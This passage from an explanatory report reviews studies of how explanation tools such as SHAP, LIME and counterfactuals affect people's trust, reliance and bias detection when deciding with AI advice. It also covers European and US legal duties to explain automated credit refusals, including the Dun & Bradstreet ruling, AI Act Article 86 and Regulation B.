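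The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them scrambled charts, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others did but considered it about as ready for use. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, which supports Rudin's preference for readable models. But nobody in either part of the study worked without a tool, so the results don't show whether the tools helped or hurt.

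*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some people saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight, and only some could see the model's weights. For almost every apartment, everyone saw the same prediction, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

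People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely, and seeing the weights made people worse at catching a large error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet at $1.5 million. People who saw the two-feature model's weights estimated the price at $1.48 million on average, while those who saw no weights gave estimates further from the model's.

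The likely cause was too much information. The difference disappeared when a message flagged the apartment as unusual, and also when people made their own estimates before they saw the model.

### More confidence, but not better decisions

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested SHAP with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases of possible fraud, bad credit and other risks in total. Some cases came with no explanation, and others with one of eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in hidden features. No version made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made people more confident. Standard measures such as faithfulness also didn't predict which explanations people found clear. A bank that chooses the method with the best faithfulness score therefore can't assume that its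 analysts will make better decisions.

Extra confidence is dangerous if it leads to over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines partly as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched to the AI's answer after first choosing a different one. With written explanations, people with no experience of AI switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the explanations were persuasive but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with experience were better at telling the difference, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

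Some results are mildly positive. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed correct AI advice and overrode incorrect advice. Written explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. But the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that explanations can improve performance, particularly for novices.

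Explanations may not make a model much easier to predict. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, a 2026 paper on written explanations of SHAP values, two language models predicted whether another model's output would rise, fall or stay similar in 60 cases. They were right 53% of the time with SHAP values alone and 58% with a written explanation added, a difference that could easily be chance. Always answering "rise" would have been right 47% of the time. This is only weak evidence about people, since language models made the predictions.

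The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, cited in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025). About half of the studies gave people explanations, which did not significantly improve their decisions.

### Noticing discriminatory advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the largest test with professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They asked 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality, or a "fair" AI, which did not. LIME supplied a grade for each characteristic, so users of the generic AI could see an applicant gain points for being male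 and lose them for being Italian. The researchers also told these users that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

People followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led people to choose fewer Italians. So professionals adopted the discrimination even though it was plainly displayed and they had been given a warning.

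But the study can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because everyone who received advice also saw the grades. Participants had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice, too. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. An employer who rewards only performance creates a similar incentive.

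The design of a chart affects whether people notice bias. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran studies in which 818 non-experts saw biased loan models explained with displays from LIME, SHAP, Anchors and two other tools. The better people understood a model, the more bias they perceived and the less they trusted it. Stating each feature's contribution explicitly helped people detect bias, although the effect was small. The researchers could also raise trust without changing the model by making its bias less noticeable, and a company that designs its own explanations could do the same. The studies measured perception and trust but didn't test whether people would overrule the model.

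In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers used a dashboard to look for planted biases in age, gender and language fluency. The participants found some of the biases and missed others.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a more positive result. They asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in varying order. For each participant, they measured the difference between the shares of each ethnic group denied parole, regardless of which group was denied more often. This difference was smallest when participants saw the charts.

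However, people made a different number of decisions in each condition, and this alone could explain the result. With eight decisions, each ethnic group has only four candidates, so one decision changes a group's denial rate by 25 percentage points. The last column shows the average gap for someone who decides every case by tossing a coin:

| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by ethnicity (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Coin toss (points) |
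|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

The observed gaps are close to those that unbiased coin tosses would produce. These figures suggest that the differing number of questions mattered, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that it would not. The charts also came from a random number generator, so they contained no information about a real model. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in every condition. The study therefore provides little evidence that explanations made anyone fairer.

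Human review can reduce bias even without explanations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) analysed the work of recruiters at the job site Jobindex, using a gender fairness score on which higher is better. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, and the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched by hand scored 0.813, and combining the two methods gave the fairest results. Gaudeul's professionals instead adopted their AI's bias, so the effect of oversight seems to depend heavily on the setting.

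### Valuing an explanation by the decision it improves

Guo and colleagues argue that a study's result is hard to interpret unless researchers know how much an explanation could have helped. They first specify a decision, meaning the possible actions, the unknown fact that makes an action right or wrong, and the payoff for each combination. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how the available information relates to that fact and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. If R is this decision-maker's average payoff, three values follow:

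- **Theoretical value:** R(all the features) − R(no information about the case)
- **Complementary value:** R(all the features) − R(the human's own decision)
- **Behavioural value:** people's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it

Suppose a loan officer reviews the classifier's decisions and currently accepts them all. Lending to someone who will repay, or refusing someone who won't, is worth 1, and a mistake is worth 0. As before, the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, and only people with a steady income repay.

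| What the ideal decision-maker knows | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Only that half of all applicants repay | 0.50 |
| The officer's decision | 0.75 |
| The officer's decision and an anchor | 0.75 |
| The officer's decision and a counterfactual | 1.00 |
| The whole application | 1.00 |

The theoretical value is 0.50 and the complementary value is 0.25, because the officer wrongly refuses the steady earners outside district A. A counterfactual can supply all 0.25, because only those steady earners are told "You would have got the loan in district A". Everyone else who was refused would need a steady income. The anchor "outside district A" supplies nothing if everyone outside the district gets it, because half of them repay and half don't. Both explanations describe the classifier accurately, and the anchor would be very useful if the decision were whether to report the bank for using district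 to decide loans.

Suppose an experiment finds that officers are right 75% of the time without the counterfactual and 80% with it. The behavioural value of the counterfactual is then 0.05, a fifth of the possible 0.25. The counterfactual already contains the necessary information, so the officers need training or a better display.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated from the features and the prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. In the example, the officer could have read the applicant's income on the form. Such an explanation is therefore useful only to people who overlook or misuse information they already have. Most people do, but a clearer form or a simple warning might help them just as much.

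### Why results differ

The decision-theoretic approach helps show why explanations improved decisions in one earlier experiment but not in another. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were poor at this on their own, so they had much to gain. LIME heatmaps, which highlighted important words, raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing people similar example reviews raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have come from what LIME revealed about the model. In the other study, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations offered almost no useful information beyond people's own judgments and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

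How well people can use an explanation also depends on their knowledge of the subject. The students in the husky experiment could recognise that snow was a bad reason to predict "wolf", and doctors could recognise that asthma shouldn't lower a patient's risk. But a fraud analyst who sees that the time of a transaction raised its score may not know whether it should have. Novices may gain more from explanations because they have more to learn, but they are also easier to mislead.

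Checking an explanation takes effort, and participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* often didn't read the explanations in detail. People could read the warning in the apartment experiment in seconds and know where to look, but with a table of weights they had to work that out.

Other researchers argue that an explanation helps only if people can use it to verify the recommendation. For example, someone can check a quoted passage against its source, but a SHAP chart doesn't show whether a borrower will repay. Guo and colleagues disagree, because a notice that a classifier is often wrong could lead people to rely more on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't verify any particular recommendation. The objection is fair, but such a notice describes the classifier's reliability rather than explaining its decisions.

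### From noticing to correcting

People who notice a fault need the authority to act on it. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When their own view of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. An employer therefore has to tell staff on what grounds they may overrule the classifier, and not penalise them for doing so.

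Staff also need to know which standard to apply. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), which examines the EU's legal requirement for human oversight, points out that people can call a decision biased only if they know what an unbiased one would have been. A developer may use a statistical measure of fairness, while courts applying EU discrimination law rely more on context. The loan officer can't decide alone which standard applies, even with an explanation that identifies district as the cause.

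Overrides need checking as well, because people sometimes overrule an AI to suit their own prejudices. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These checks matter even more if the bank uses overrides as training data, since the next classifier could learn the staff's prejudices.

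Finally, somebody has to be able to change the model. The crowd workers in the LIME experiment improved a classifier because researchers retrained it after each round. A loan officer who overrides the classifier to approve a steady earner from outside district A helps that applicant, but the classifier will still reject the next similar one. To fix this, the bank has to report the overrides to a developer who can remove the term for income and district, and then test the new version before using it. If the bank bought the classifier, its contract has to let it demand the change or stop using the product.

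## Legal duties to explain decisions

When a bank uses a classifier to decide on loans, a refused applicant can often demand a reason under both European and American law. The laws differ on which decisions this right covers and how much the bank has to reveal, and neither prescribes a particular explanation method.

### Automated decisions in European data-protection law

Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone generally may not be based solely on automated processing. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank may still decide this way if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer give their point of view, contest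 the decision and ask for a person to step in.

Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

These rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to avoid them by having a loan officer make the final decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, however, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank probably can't avoid the rule by having an officer accept whatever the classifier recommends.

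### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court settled much of the disagreement about Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused CK, a customer, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The information it gave her also showed that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

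An expert appointed by the Austrian court said CK would need the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can tell which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a model's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court added that the Austrian judges could accept an account of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court didn't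 use the term.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal such a secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

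If the loan classifier decides alone, the bank must tell the applicant that the classifier used income, debt and district, and explain in words how they led to the refusal. Sending the formula would probably not be enough, even though it is only one line long. If the bank claimed that its use of district was a trade secret, it would have to disclose that use to the authority or court.

The words "actually applied" also pose a problem for some post-hoc explanations, because a surrogate can match every decision and still describe a different calculation, as with the explanation that used ethnicity in place of district. The Court did not discuss how closely an explanation must match the model, so lower courts will have to decide whether an approximation is acceptable.

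### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR misses because a person made them. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation of an organisation's decision if it is based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

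Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. If the classifier refuses an applicant automatically, they would use the GDPR. If a loan officer considers the score and then refuses, Article 86 could apply instead. District would be a main element of that decision, even if the officer did not realise it.

The start date of this right is less clear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't name Article 86, so that article seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed. Because the right depends on that classification, a bank could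 argue that nobody can invoke the right until December 2027.

The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that are already in use when the postponed rules begin, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption could free a bank from Article 86 for as long as it kept its existing classifier. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for the applicant's request.

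BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should also guide how Article 86 is interpreted, since both laws refer to "meaningful" information. BEUC wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give their reasons promptly if they think they owe no explanation.

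None of these rights gives the applicant approval rates by ethnicity, which the bank may not be able to calculate. The 2026 amendments make calculating them easier by allowing organisations to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data would not be adequate and that they delete the sensitive data afterwards. This permission doesn't oblige a bank to look for bias.

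### Specific reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the regulation's official interpretations, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

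The interpretations also suggest two ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods resemble a feature attribution with a particular choice of background data.

In the loan example, people who only just pass live in district A and have a steady income and high debt. If the bank assigns the whole joint term for income and district to district, these people get 0.30 points for income, 0 for debt and 0.20 for district. The refused applicant gets 0.30 for income, 0.10 for debt and 0 for district, so the reason for refusal is district. A comparison with all applicants gives the same reason. But if the bank splits the joint term equally, the people who only just pass get 0.40 for income and 0.10 for district.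 The applicant is then 0.10 short on both, and the notice could list income as a reason for refusal even though the applicant's income is already steady.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. It warned lenders in Circular 2023-03 not to pick a reason from its sample form if it didn't reflect the real one. The form lists insufficient income and length of residence, for example, but not the applicant's district, so the bank would have to write that in if that was the reason.

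The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. However, the National Consumer Law Center points out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations did not change (NCLC, 2025), so the bank must still give the applicant specific and accurate reasons. The withdrawal removed the regulator's explicit statement that using a black-box model does not excuse a lender from this duty, and lenders may now be more willing to test that point.

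### Unequal outcomes in lending

The rules on unequal outcomes have changed more than the duty to give reasons. Regulation B used to recognise disparate impact, which could make a lender liable for a neutral policy that harmed a protected group without good reason, even if the harm was unintended. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that a rule published on 22 April 2026 expressly eliminated this test from 21 July.

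At least two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organisations filed one on 29 October 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a suit by a civil rights group as widening an existing legal battle.

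Under the new rule, the refused applicant would have to argue that the bank treated people differently because of ethnicity, for instance by deliberately using district as a proxy. It is no longer enough to show that the bank approves half of the people inside district A and nobody outside it. Different treatment is hard to prove if a learning algorithm found the pattern and nobody at the bank chose it. Commentary published by Mondaq advises lenders to concentrate on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination but to keep checking for unequal outcomes, because liability for disparate impact remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The applicant's options may therefore depend on the state and on whether the loan was a mortgage.

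This makes the stated reason for a refusal more important. An outside group could once have built a case mainly on approval rates, but a claim about a proxy needs evidence that the bank used the applicant's district, and a refusal notice can provide it.

### Three kinds of reason for the same refusal

All the reasons in this table are true of the refused applicant, who has a steady income and low debt and lives outside district A:

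| Kind of reason | What the bank tells the applicant | What the applicant learns about district |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution, compared with all applicants | Income added 0.175 to your score, low debt added 0.05, and your address took off 0.075 | It counted against them |
| Attribution, compared with applicants outside district A | Income added 0.15, low debt added 0.05, and your address made no difference | Nothing |
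| Counterfactual | You would have got the loan in district A | It decided their case |
| Readable rule | We lend only to people in district A who have a steady income | It excludes everyone outside |

The first attribution would probably satisfy Regulation B, because it identifies the one factor that lowered the score. The second would not, because it contains no reason for a refusal. Both are correct Shapley values, so either would meet a requirement to "provide SHAP values".

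The counterfactual gives this applicant a much stronger complaint and matches what the Court of Justice suggested, but it concerns only one person. The rule shows that the bank lends to nobody outside the district, so a lawyer could use it on behalf of everyone who lives there.

Neither the counterfactual nor the rule mentions debt, although debt is part of the score. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, applicants must be able to understand which of their data the bank used. A good answer in Europe would therefore include a list of the data used and either the rule or, if no short rule is accurate, a counterfactual. An American notice could be as short as "location of residence". Applicants would learn from it that their address mattered, but not that it settled the decision.

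### What financial supervisors want from an explanation

Bank supervisors also care about explanations, mainly because a bank that doesn't understand its models may misjudge its risks. In *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues warn that current explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They also note that few authorities have issued specific guidance on managing model risk, and that much of the existing guidance doesn't explicitly mention explainability.

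They suggest that supervisors may need to accept less explainable models that perform better, provided that banks assess the risks and add safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit where banks use them or set a minimum for that amount.

A capital floor is sensible for a bank's stability because it protects depositors if the classifier misjudges risk. But it doesn't provide a reason for refusing a particular loan, so a model that satisfies the supervisor could still leave the bank unable to meet its duty to explain the refusal to the customer.

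### When the bank chooses its own explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for legal duties like these. In an adversarial context, the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. The bank wants its refusal to stand, while the applicant wants grounds to challenge it. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data, and the resulting explanations usually have no agreed correct answer to be checked against. It can therefore pick the explanation that suits it best without saying anything false. Bordt and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should decide what each duty is meant to achieve, because other mechanisms often achieve it better.

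The two attributions in the table support this argument. The applicant sees only one of them and would need access to the classifier to learn that the other exists. With that access, the applicant could change the district and see the effect, and would not need the bank's explanation. The argument is weaker against a readable rule that the bank actually uses, because there is only one such rule to report.

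BEUC makes the best case for demanding reasons anyway, although it doesn't discuss Bordt and colleagues. It argues that without an explanation, people can't spot errors or discrimination, or judge whether a complaint is worthwhile. Even an imperfect reason can help them do this. If the bank cited income in its notice, the applicant could show proof of a steady income and ask what else had counted. The bank would then have to reveal the role of district or defend a reason that was plainly wrong.

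CK's case is evidence for both views. The agency's information conflicted with the refusal, and she couldn't verify it herself. But the conflict gave the Austrian court a reason to doubt the agency's account, and the court wouldn't have had that reason if the agency had told her nothing. The process was also slow for a dispute over a €10 phone contract. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, and the Court of Justice ruled on what the agency had to tell her more than five years later.

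Bordt and colleagues are right that a bank's own explanation is poor evidence that its decision was lawful, but it can still be a useful starting point for a complaint. It is most useful if someone other than the bank can check it, which the AI Act partly provides for. Under the 2026 amendments, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents about a high-risk system through the authority that supervises it. If the documents don't settle the matter, these bodies can ask that authority to organise technical tests, which could include submitting the same loan application from both sides of the district boundary. Much of this depends on records that banks need not produce until December 2027.
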